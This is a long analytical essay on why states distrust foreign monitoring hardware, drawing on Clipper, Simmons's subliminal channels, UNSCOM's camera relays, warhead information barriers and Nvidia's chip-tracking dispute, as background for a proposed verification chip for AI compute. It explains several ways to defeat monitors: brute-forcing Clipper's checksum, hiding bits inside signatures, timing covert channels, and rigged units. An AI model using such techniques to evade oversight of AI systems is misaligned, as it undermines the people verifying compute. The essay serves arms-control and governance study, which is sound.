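ISO's committee said that the cancellation was not a judgement on the ciphers' security or quality, and nobody has shown that either contains a backdoor. It is hard to say how much Dual EC contributed to the outcome. Opponents also complained that the designers had published no peer-reviewed paper, that industry had not adopted the ciphers and that nobody clearly needed them. ISO already recognised two other ciphers for small devices, PRESENT and CLEFIA, as Tech Monitor notes. A designer with a clean record might also have failed after refusing to answer so many questions. Dual EC's main effect was probably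 to make delegates unwilling to give the NSA the benefit of the doubt.

In November 2018, seven months after the vote in Wuhan, ISO did publish standards for using Simon and Speck in radio-frequency identification tags, the chips that shops and warehouses use to track goods. A different committee, which deals with automatic identification, was responsible for them and confirmed the Simon standard in 2024. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* presents the standards as important to the industry. A 2017 post on the blog of ESMT, a Berlin business school, had argued that headlines about the NSA's retreat were misleading because its ciphers were still on their way into an international standard. That was true of the tag standards but not of the one in dispute.

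### The Clipper chip

The US government announced its access to the Clipper chip in advance, unlike its access to Crypto AG's machines. The Clinton administration unveiled the chip in April 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls while letting police with legal authority listen in. The NSA had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and kept it classified.

Each chip had its own permanent key. The government split a copy of this key into two parts, each useless alone, and gave one to NIST and one to the Treasury Department. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short access field containing its serial number and an encrypted copy of the key for that call, which could be decrypted with the permanent key. Investigators with a warrant could read the serial number, collect the two parts of the permanent key, and use it to decrypt the call's key.

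A foreign company that bought a Clipper phone would have given two US agencies the means to decrypt its calls. Even a company that suspected no hidden backdoor could find this unattractive, and it could buy encryption without such a feature from makers outside the United States. The administration was willing to let firms export the chip, but no significant foreign market developed. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued encryption guidelines that did not endorse the American approach, although the US government had pressed for it.

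Americans didn't want the Clipper chip either, so foreign distrust of US intelligence can't fully explain its failure. When NIST asked for comments on making it a federal standard, only two of about 320 were favourable. Companies disliked the secret cipher and the cost of special hardware, and civil-liberties groups objected in principle to the government holding keys. The NSA declassified the cipher, Skipjack, in 1998, and outside cryptographers found no backdoor in it, but by then it was too late to save the chip.

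Clipper also failed to guarantee the government's access. The receiving chip checked a 16-bit checksum in the access field and would not work if the checksum was wrong. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try random fields until one passed, which took 65,536 attempts on average, or about 42 minutes on the prototype he tested. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but the field would be useless to investigators. A host state could try something similar with a verification chip, keeping the processor running while sending the inspectors worthless reports.

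### Sales of American technology after 2013

Forecasts of what the Snowden disclosures would cost American companies appeared within months. In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that US cloud-computing firms could lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. It assumed they would lose 10 to 20 per cent of the foreign market to competitors. James Staten of the research firm Forrester thought losses could reach $180 billion if one also counted American customers and other kinds of hosting. Both estimates were projections that depended largely on the assumed loss of market share.

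Revenue at Amazon's cloud business, the largest provider, rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. These figures include sales to American customers, and foreign sales might have grown even faster without the disclosures, but growth this large makes it unlikely that foreign customers left American providers in large numbers.

In 2015 Microsoft announced a German cloud service in which a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, not Microsoft, would control access to customers' data. This addressed the fear of American surveillance fairly directly. But the service cost more than Microsoft's ordinary one and had fewer features, and in 2018 Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for it. Many businesses evidently cared more about price and convenience than about surveillance.

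Some governments moved away from American suppliers. Germany's interior ministry said in 2014 that it would end a contract with the American telephone company Verizon, and it moved the work to Deutsche Telekom. Reuters found in 2015 that the number of Cisco products on the Chinese central government's approved purchasing list had fallen from 60 in 2012 to none by late 2014.

Sales figures can't show how much the Snowden disclosures affected Chinese purchases of US technology. Cisco's orders in China fell by 18 per cent in the quarter that ended in October 2013, but demand was weak across emerging markets, and orders fell by the same amount in India and Mexico and by more in Brazil and Russia. China had also been trying to replace foreign technology for years. Alibaba began removing IBM, Oracle and EMC products from its systems well before the disclosures, and Chinese purchasing policy already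 favoured domestic suppliers. The disclosures gave officials a security argument for replacing foreign products, which they already wanted to do, and may have sped up the process.

### Alternatives, expertise and votes

Disclosure mattered much more in some cases than in others, possibly because the cases differed in whether buyers had an alternative, could assess the design, and had a vote on accepting it.

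| Case | Alternative | Able to assess the design | Vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG in the 1990s | Few that the agencies did not control | Rarely | No | Several customers left or suspended contracts, but others stayed |
| Simon and Speck | Yes, two ciphers already in the standard | Yes, though the NSA withheld its analysis | Yes, and a minority could block | ISO cancelled the project |
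| Clipper chip | Yes | Not the cipher, but the access was public | Only on the OECD's guidelines | Almost no foreign demand |
| US cloud services after 2013 | Yes, but often dearer or less capable | Rarely | No | Strong growth overall |
| US network equipment in China after 2013 | Yes, increasingly Chinese | Partly | The state controlled official purchases | Cisco disappeared from the approved list |

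The availability of an alternative fits the outcomes best. Buyers mostly gave up American or American-controlled products when they could do so easily, and otherwise found reasons to keep them. Expertise seems to matter because it turns a vague suspicion into a specific objection, such as the one to Simon's security margin. The Egyptians had only a vague suspicion. When Widman questioned them about their complaints, they criticised features unrelated to security, so he knew they were guessing. A vote matters because it lets a few sceptics with expertise decide for everyone, whereas each of Crypto AG's sceptical customers could only leave on its own.

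This is a hypothesis drawn from five cases, which are too few to separate three factors that often occur together. The cases also differ in how strong the disclosure was, and in Clipper there was no deception to disclose. The tag standards are an exception, because one ISO committee approved the same ciphers that another refused, even though the same alternatives existed. Perhaps efficiency matters more on a tag that costs a few cents, or specialists in tracking goods worried less about the NSA than cryptographers did.

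A state negotiating over a verification chip would have more leverage than any of Crypto AG's customers had. It could refuse to sign until its experts were satisfied, and a capable state such as China could assess at least part of the design. If the hypothesis is right, its negotiators would behave more like ISO's sceptics than like the Argentines in 1982, and they could reject the chip because the US refused to answer technical questions, even if nobody had found anything wrong with it. But they would have fewer alternatives than the sceptics did. A customer who distrusted Simon could switch to PRESENT immediately, while a government that rejects the only workable verification chip may have to give up the agreement as well.

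## Suspicion of monitoring equipment in arms control

Nuclear negotiators have long had to choose between accepting a device they distrust and losing an agreement. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union would each have to bury seismometers on the other's territory to check a ban on nuclear tests. Gustavus Simmons, who headed cryptography at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked for nearly two decades on how both countries could trust such instruments, assuming that each would cheat if it could.

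### Messages the host can read but not forge

An American seismometer in Siberia would send its readings home over channels the Soviets controlled. The Americans would need to know that nobody had replaced the record of an explosion with one from a quiet day. They could encrypt the readings, but then the Soviets could not tell what the instrument was sending. Simmons's solution, which he called authentication without secrecy, was to let the Soviets read every message without being able to forge any.

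*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives the example of a 48-bit message followed by 16 zeros. The instrument uses a secret key to encrypt all 64 bits as one block. The host uses a different key, which can only decrypt, to confirm that the message contains the expected reading and 16 zeros, and then sends it on. To forge a message, the host would have to guess a ciphertext that decrypts to something ending in 16 zeros, and each guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of succeeding.

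This requires a cipher with separate keys for encryption and decryption. If one key did both, the Americans could not give it to the Soviets until each message had been sent, and the Soviets would have to trust them in the meantime.

### Ten hidden bits

Simmons found a flaw in this kind of scheme while studying a plan for counting missiles. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering how to show Moscow the number of Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. Trucks would shuffle 100 missiles among the silos, sometimes carrying a dummy load, so that a surprise attack would have to hit all 1,000. A sealed Soviet sensor in each silo would sign a single bit, missile or no missile, and send it to Moscow through an American facility. More than 100 "missile" reports would mean the Americans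 had cheated.

According to ScienceBlogs (2018), the experts had already approved the plan when it reached Sandia, which was helping to design the hardware. Simmons realised that the Soviet module could hide extra information inside a valid authentication code. He called this a subliminal channel. Ten hidden bits would be enough to name any silo, because ten bits have 2^10 = 1,024 possible values. Silo 613, for instance, is 1001100101 in binary. Moscow could then aim at 100 silos instead of 1,000. (The module would also have to know which silo it was in, or Moscow would have to find out some other way where each module had gone.)

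In the simplest version, the module secretly has two encryption keys instead of one. It encrypts the message with the first key to send a hidden 0 and with the second to send a hidden 1. The host's key decrypts either ciphertext to the message he expected. The receiver, who knows both encryption keys, encrypts the message again with each to see which one the module used.

These hidden bits weaken protection against forgery. If a code has 16 bits of authentication and the module uses ten of them for a silo number, only six are left, and a forger's chance of success rises from 1 in 65,536 to 1 in 64. Schemes such as DSA avoid this problem because they use a new random number for each signature, which gives the same message an enormous number of valid signatures. The textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* describes how a module could try random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature,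 such as bits 72 to 81, match the silo number. This takes about 1,000 attempts on average.

If the receiver knows the signing key, the module can hide a much longer message by using it in place of the random number. In one scheme that Simmons examined, a signature consists of two numbers, x and y, which satisfy

message = signing key × x + random number × y

In a tiny version of the scheme, only the last digit of each side has to match. Suppose the signing key is 3 and the message is 1, for "missile". To hide a 9, the module uses it as its random number. A public rule then gives x = 6, the remainder when 2^9 = 512 is divided by 11. The module chooses y = 7, because 3 × 6 + 9 × 7 = 81, which ends in 1. The Americans can confirm with a public key that 6 and 7 are a valid signature. But Moscow knows the signing key, so it can work out that 18 plus 7 times the hidden digit must end in 1, which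 is true only if the digit is 9.

This reverses the Dual EC attack on signatures, in which someone who knew the random number could calculate the key. With numbers of realistic size, the Americans would have no practical way to tell the hidden message from a random number.

The treaty problem was still classified when Simmons published the idea in 1983, so he presented it as a puzzle about two prisoners whose warden reads their letters. *On the limits of steganography* calls this a ruse to interest academics in the problem.

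The NSA thought the method worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice. According to Simmons, the missile plan was dropped because of its cost, not the flaw. The historical details are shaky. Simmons was ScienceBlogs' only source, and he wrote about 20 years later, when he no longer understood some of his own notes. One ScienceBlogs reader objected that the SALT II treaty of 1979 did not require a cut in Minutemen. Simmons may have confused them with the newer MX missile, though the mathematics is sound either way.

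### What each side had to reveal

For test-ban monitoring, the designers tried to minimize what each side had to take on trust. They planned to put the seismometers in a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete, so that the instruments would probably register any attempt to dig them out. The package would generate its signing key only after both sides had sealed it. Otherwise, a government could disown an embarrassing message by claiming that the official in charge of the key had defected and forged it.

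The designers chose RSA, a two-key system, to sign the roughly 100 million bits of data a day. In its basic form, RSA allows only one valid signature for each message, so the instrument cannot hide information in the choice of signature. The host would still worry about hidden functions in equipment built by the other side. Under one type of proposal, the supplier would make several units and let the host dismantle a sample. If the supplier rigged one of ten units and the host dismantled nine at random, there would be a one in ten chance that the rigged unit was left intact. But the host must also be able to recognise a rigged unit, which the Swiss army's signals office could not do with Crypto AG's machine in 1983.

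In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons (1988) chained together two or more authentication channels, each from a different party. A forger would need every party's help, so each party has to trust only the channel it contributed. A host could not claim that the inspecting state alone had forged a report of a violation, and outside arbiters could rely on the report too.

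In exchange, the host gives up the secrecy of its seismic data, and the inspecting state can no longer collect data privately. Neither has to reveal its secret key. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes a more recent American device, the Red Box, which lets the host review the data and black out parts of it while the inspecting state can still confirm that the rest is genuine.

Simmons's scheme protects data only after the instrument has collected them. It does not address an instrument that records something it shouldn't or sends data by another route. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, points out that an instrument could also signal through variations in timing, for example by sending some reports slightly late. The host could stop this by holding each message and forwarding it on a fixed schedule.

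Desmedt's own proposal deals with hidden digital messages by having the host country mix its own random numbers into the exchange. These scramble anything the sender has hidden but still let the receiver confirm who sent the message. The sender can still signal one bit by breaking off the exchange, but the host would notice.

### The cameras in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) went into Iraq to eliminate the country's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. In 1993 it began installing cameras, which eventually covered more than 300 sites. Inspectors drove out to collect the tapes until March 1996, when the cameras began sending images to Baghdad through radio relay stations, with Iraq's consent.

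Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that the American technicians who installed and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in the equipment. The antennas picked up microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops, which were hard to intercept from aircraft or satellites because the narrow beams ran from hilltop to hilltop. The messages had little to do with banned weapons. One inspector said UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps.

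UNSCOM was also involved in a separate eavesdropping operation, which its leaders had approved. The two are easy to confuse, and US officials took different positions on them.

| | Radio scanners | Camera relays |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Scanners carried by inspectors, then automatic receivers | Antennas hidden in relay stations |
| Target | Security units that protected Saddam Hussein and hid weapons | Ordinary military communications |
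| Who knew at UNSCOM | Its leaders | Reportedly only the chairman's American deputy |
| US position | Confirmed in January 1999 | Neither confirmed nor denied |

UNSCOM first used the scanners to learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who then chaired UNSCOM, approved their use in 1996, and inspectors recorded warnings that an inspection team was on its way to a site. In March 1998 the United States took over, installed automatic receivers and sent the messages to the NSA. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that U.S. officials said they gave UNSCOM everything relevant to its work and kept other material for themselves. UNSCOM had to take their word for what its own operation had found, and its officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to inspect the raw material at NSA headquarters.

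The evidence for the camera relays is weaker, because it comes from unnamed US government employees and documents the public has not seen. Ekeus didn't believe the claim, and told Gellman that Iraqi counterintelligence was "dismantling these stations all the time" and would have noticed anything that didn't belong. This is a serious objection, but a relay station needs antennas anyway, and an extra one may not have looked out of place.

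The report is probably true, and the official responses make it more credible. In January 1999 a senior US official said that the United States had not put people on UN teams to be its agents. In late February a State Department spokesman dismissed charges of espionage inside UNSCOM as useful only to Saddam Hussein's propaganda. But when Gellman asked about the relays, spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department would not repeat any categorical denial. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, made a wider allegation that an inspection team with nine CIA officials might have orchestrated a coup attempt in June 1996, but he did not prove all his claims, according to a newspaper account cited by CBS News.

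Officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting arms control, but thought the stakes were high enough to justify it and discovery was unlikely. They also wanted a source of Iraqi military messages that did not depend on a UN body. Fairly soon, an Iranian agent in Baghdad reported that the Americans seemed to be running an interception operation from the UN's headquarters there. Britain intercepted his message and asked the NSA about it in May 1997, but the NSA gave no explanation.

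Inspections had already broken down before the disclosures, so the disclosures did not cause the breakdown. Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998. UNSCOM withdrew in December, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq refused to let it return. The main newspaper reports appeared in January and March 1999. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying and was at least partly right, but it also obstructed them to hide material and wanted an end to economic sanctions. Its behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how a government with nothing to hide would have reacted.

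The disclosures affected plans for a new inspection system. A UN panel recommended that inspectors should be UN employees wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments, and that monitoring should serve only the Security Council's resolutions. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* connects this advice to the spying reports. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees. Iraq kept the inspectors out until November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. The new staffing rule may have made inspections more acceptable to other governments, but the threat of war seems to have mattered far more to Iraq.

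State Department spokesman James Rubin argued that UNSCOM was no precedent because other arms-control arrangements are voluntary. He had a point, but a state that is free to reject a verification chip could see UNSCOM as a good reason to reject it. US officials apparently thought that access to Iraqi troop communications justified the risk of compromising a UN system, and the secrets inside a Chinese AI data centre could be worth much more to them. UN ownership of the equipment would offer little reassurance if American technicians installed and repaired it.

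### A green light or a red one

Monitoring a warhead is harder than monitoring an earthquake, because the host can't let the inspectors see the data. Plutonium gives off gamma rays with characteristic energies, so measuring them can confirm that a sealed container holds weapons material. But a full measurement could also reveal details of the weapon's design. A device called an information barrier therefore takes the measurement, compares it with criteria both sides have agreed on, and shows only a yes or no, usually as a green or red light.

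The host would fear that the device stores or transmits the measurement, while the inspectors would fear that the host has rigged the device to show green for an empty container. They cannot settle this by looking at the data, because the barrier exists to hide it.

Britain and Norway began working on this problem together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so Britain was obliged not to show the Norwegians anything that would help them design one. The two countries swapped roles for a 2009 exercise in Norway. Norwegians played the nuclear-armed host, British specialists played the inspectors, and radioactive cobalt stood in for the warhead. The swap let both teams handle the equipment without exposing real secrets, and gave each team experience of the other's worries.

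Britain and Norway designed their information barrier jointly and kept it simple. Specialists from both sides could question each component before it went in and reject any they couldn't understand. If Britain had supplied the barrier alone, Norwegian inspectors would have had to search a finished product for tricks.

Agreeing on a design doesn't prove that a particular unit follows it. Random selection can help, as in the proposals for seismometers. Suppose the host builds ten units, and the inspectors choose one at random to measure the warhead and take four others home to dismantle. If the host rigs one unit, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the inspectors will use it. The host's best plan is to rig two. There is then a 2 in 10 chance that the inspectors will use a rigged unit and, if they do, a 5 in 9 chance that they won't dismantle the other one, so the plan would work 1 time in 9. A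 host that needed to cheat on several warheads would soon be caught.

The host, too, can dismantle units to look for hidden memory or transmitters. However, it is unlikely to let the inspectors take away the unit that measured the warhead, because the electronics might still contain secret data. The inspectors can then dismantle only identical units that were not used. They also need seals and constant surveillance to be sure that nobody altered the chosen unit between the selection and the measurement.

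Testing the equipment on a cobalt source in an exercise is much easier than testing it on a real warhead in a guarded weapons plant. Even with plutonium, a green light would show only that the container held material with the agreed properties, which a lump of plutonium might have without being a warhead. Researchers are also still looking for better ways to detect tampering with the detectors. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's page *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists a January 2026 paper on the subject.

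Dismantling a modern chip also has limited value for finding a hardware trojan. To get around this, the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1970s processor that Apple used in its early computers. It has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to see under an ordinary microscope. The makers of old 6502s could also hardly have rigged them for a warhead inspection that nobody had yet thought of. The maker of a verification chip, however, would know its purpose from the start.

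## How China and other buyers have responded to US chips with tracking functions

The United States has not yet offered a rival a verification chip under an agreement, so the closest evidence of how China would respond is a dispute over whether Nvidia's AI processors should report their location. The dispute began in May 2025 with an American attempt to stop chip smuggling, and by the end of July China's internet regulator was questioning Nvidia about backdoors.

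### How timing limits where a chip can be

To verify a chip's location, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its private key and sends back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay shows the farthest it could be from the server. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald explains that modern AI processors can already prove their identity this way.

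Suppose a company buys chips for a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, just across the water from Singapore. A server in Singapore sends a number to one of the chips and gets a valid reply 4 milliseconds later. The signal had to travel both ways, so the chip is at most 2 milliseconds away. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, which puts the chip within 600 kilometres. Signals in optical fibre are about a third slower, so the real limit is nearer 400. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light, so the chip can't be there.

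A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, unless someone has copied its private key and set up a computer in Johor to answer for it. A slow reply is much weaker evidence that the chip is far away, because network congestion or an indirect cable route could also cause the delay. A chip that never replies could be in China, or it could just be switched off.

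The location check does not reveal who is using the chip or what it is computing, so a chip in Johor could pass every check while training a Chinese model. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that a company can use chips in another country without importing any components. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of Johor's data-centre capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*.

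The timing test also reveals very little about the owner's secrets to a foreign government. The software and firmware that respond to the server are a greater risk to the owner, because whoever can update them could add other functions.

### The first bill and the H20 summons

The first American proposal included a way to stop chips from working. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, wanted chips to report their rough location and not to start without the right export licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. According to the same article, Alphabet reportedly uses similar location technology to protect its own AI chips from theft.

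Foster then co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. The original text of the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in covered chips. It also ordered a study of further functions, which would check a chip's workload, slow the chip down or shut it off, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for the government to explore location verification.

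Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful processor, to sell in China within US export limits. The US government restricted its export in April 2025, but in mid-July Nvidia said it expected to receive licences to sell it again. TechInformed reports that on 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over alleged "backdoor safety risks" in the chip, including potential tracking and remote shutdown.

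In its notice, the regulator gave two reasons for concern: American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had said that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit documents, but did not claim that anyone had found a backdoor in an H20.

The first reason was true, and the second was partly true, at least for tracking. Transformer reports a successful demonstration of the method on Nvidia's H100, which is from the same generation as the H20. But a chip that can prove its identity reports its location only after someone installs software to run the test. The claim about remote shutdown had less support, since Sharma found no widely documented case of Nvidia disabling a customer's chips over an export violation.

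Independent specialists disagree about the risks of tracking, but less sharply than the two governments. Security specialists cited in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* say that engineers can build location verification without compromising the chip or the customer's confidentiality. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that the bill could create new vulnerabilities. Both could be right, because the risk may depend on how well engineers build the feature, but neither view is evidence of what the H20 contained.

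### From denial to compulsory tracking

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* It cited the Clipper chip as a warning against building government access into hardware. Nvidia aimed the post at Washington as much as Beijing, since it wanted to keep its Chinese customers and to discourage Congress from requiring new functions. The denial could still be true, but Chinese officials had no reason to accept it on trust. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a commentary demanding convincing proof that the chips were secure, which no supplier could easily provide for a processor with tens of billions of transistors.

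Four months later, Reuters revealed that Nvidia had built its own location software. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes it as an optional update that could indicate which country a chip was in. The software estimated location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. TRT World reports that Nvidia planned to offer it first on its newer Blackwell chips and was looking for ways to support older ones.

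This software became Fleet Intelligence, which has been generally available since May 2026. According to TecnoAndroid, the customer installs an open-source program on its servers, and the program sends data from the chips to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia says the program cannot control the chips. "There is no kill switch," the company told CNBC, in a statement that Vietnam Star reproduces.

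A customer's engineers can check much of this by reading the program's code, but they cannot check the chip's firmware in the same way, or what Nvidia does with the data. Besides location, the program reports usage, temperature, power consumption and faults, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). A rival government that could see these figures for a whole data centre could probably tell when a large training run began and ended.

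Nvidia soon made the optional software a condition of doing business with it. In early November 2026 Bloomberg reported that new cloud partners in Southeast Asia had to enrol. Partners get preferred access to Nvidia's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. The system already covered more than 100,000 processors, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia also promised physical inspections, but did not say when the rule would take effect or what would happen to a company that refused.

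Nvidia's position on whether tracking was feasible also looks inconsistent. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the Chip Security Act partly because its requirements might not be workable. But Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that of course they could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Foster's account is uncorroborated. He said the company never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Still, Nvidia had demonstrated software that could estimate which country a chip was in before the association objected. A host state considering an Nvidia verification chip would have to rely on Nvidia's account of what the chip can do.

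### What the bill came to say about kill switches

The bill became less demanding as it gained support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, as FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records. By then the required mechanisms could include on-site audits or legal attestations instead of location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026).

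The wording changed between *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), a discussion draft, and *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), both by the bill's Republican sponsor, Bill Huizenga.

| Version | Deadline after enactment | What exported chips need | Kill switches | Later additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | 180 days | Location verification | The bill orders a study that covers them | Depend on the study |
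| August 2025 draft | One year | A mechanism that permits location verification | The draft does not require them | The Commerce Secretary must require any improvements the study identifies |
| June 2026 amendment | One year | A mechanism that can show illegal diversion, which may be an audit | The amendment does not direct the Secretary to require them | The Secretary may require improvements |

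Supporters of the Chip Security Act overstate its safeguards against features such as kill switches. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. But the clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring functions that could hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing stops a chip from working outside a permitted area). The clause doesn't ban these functions, so Nvidia could still add a kill switch voluntarily. The June amendment also leaves the Commerce Secretary's other enforcement powers intact.

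The clause has some value. The same amendment tells the Secretary to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when considering improvements, and it does not direct the Secretary to require physical changes to the hardware for tracking. An official who wanted to impose a kill switch would have to find authority elsewhere and defend a policy that Congress had chosen not to order. But Infobae reports that Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting. That requirement would have much the same effect as a kill switch.

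The Senate had put the Act in its version of the annual defence bill by November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include it in the final package, Eastland reports. Her sources said the Act and two related bills had changed very little in the final negotiations. But Congress had not released the text, so outsiders could not check whether the kill-switch clause was still in it. Congress also still had to pass the package, though it has passed the annual defence bill every year for half a century.

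### The older record in Chinese arguments

Chinese organisations have publicly cited the history of Crypto AG. In February 2020, when American officials alleged that Huawei could secretly enter mobile networks, the company said the Snowden leaks showed that the United States had long done this itself. It called that week's Washington Post report on Crypto AG further proof. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of similar hypocrisy over Juniper in 2021.

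China's notice summoning Nvidia over the H20 chip relied on what American lawmakers and experts were saying in 2025, so it does not show that Crypto AG, Snowden's documents or Dual EC prompted the summons. Those cases may have made Chinese officials more suspicious of the chip, but that is an inference. A regulator would have had grounds to question Nvidia in July 2025 even if Crypto AG had never sold rigged machines, because members of Congress had openly proposed tracking exported chips and disabling unlicensed ones.

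If China objects to proposals for tracking and shutdown, the United States could partly answer the objection by dropping them and opening the verification chip's design. If China objects because of the record of American intelligence, no change to the published design will fully answer it, because Crypto AG's customers also received documents that described rigged machines as secure.

### What officials said and what companies bought

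In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that, in addition to the summons, Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. The following month the Financial Times reported that the cyberspace regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how Washington reopened a route for sales of the more powerful H200 in January 2026. US chipmakers eventually received approval to sell about 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, including H200s and a comparable AMD model, according to The Korea Times. That figure covers approved sales rather than deliveries. Nvidia said in August 2026 that its revenue from Chinese data centres was close to zero, The Standard reports, which fits Bessent's later remark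 about weak orders for the H200. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October. The two revenue figures may cover different products as well as different periods, so they don't necessarily conflict.

Illegal purchases suggest that Chinese companies wanted American chips much more than official sales indicate. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. These chips would have supplied about 10 per cent of the country's AI training capacity, or as much as 40 per cent on the highest estimates. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled goods directly.

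Court cases give firmer figures, though they are still allegations. US prosecutors say that one intermediary in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that about $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of 2025. According to Exame, they also say that the smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors. If so, verification by the chip itself would be harder to fake than a warehouse inspection. The research group C4ADS traced only $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips along regional smuggling routes, but it also linked the Singapore company Megaspeed to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the purchases do not prove that it diverted the hardware.

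A Chinese firm that pays a smuggler for an Nvidia processor evidently isn't deterred by the possibility of a backdoor. Renting chips in Malaysia exposes the firm's work even more directly, because a foreign company operates the building where its data is held. But these buyers mostly wanted computing power for commercial models, and they can accept a small risk of American spying in exchange for a better product, as most of Microsoft's German customers did after Snowden. A government that uses the same chip for military work would have far more to lose. The purchases therefore show that many Chinese companies will tolerate American hardware, but they don't show that the Chinese state trusts it.

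### Fear, industrial policy or bargaining

Fear of backdoors is a reasonable explanation for the summons, since security officials had a duty to take US moves toward chip tracking seriously. The summons came about a week after the White House's plan endorsed work on location verification, while the first version of the Chip Security Act was still before Congress.

The pattern of purchases fits support for domestic chips better than fear of backdoors. Chinese officials mainly discouraged purchases of the weaker models that Nvidia made for China, which local manufacturers had the best chance of matching. According to the Financial Times, the instruction about the RTX Pro 6000D came after regulators judged that Chinese processors were now as good as the Nvidia models available in China. In August 2025, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to state television, criticised the H20 as unsafe,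 outdated and bad for the environment. The last two complaints would be irrelevant if the writer believed that the chip contained an American backdoor.

Security fears and industrial policy can also reinforce each other. American export controls give China a strong reason to make its own chips even if no Nvidia chip has hidden functions. In April 2025 Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China by changing a rule, without using a kill switch. A country that depends on American processors can lose access to new ones at any time. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has told Washington that export bans push Chinese rivals to innovate, while legal sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Chinese planners could see that dependence as a good reason to buy from Huawei instead.

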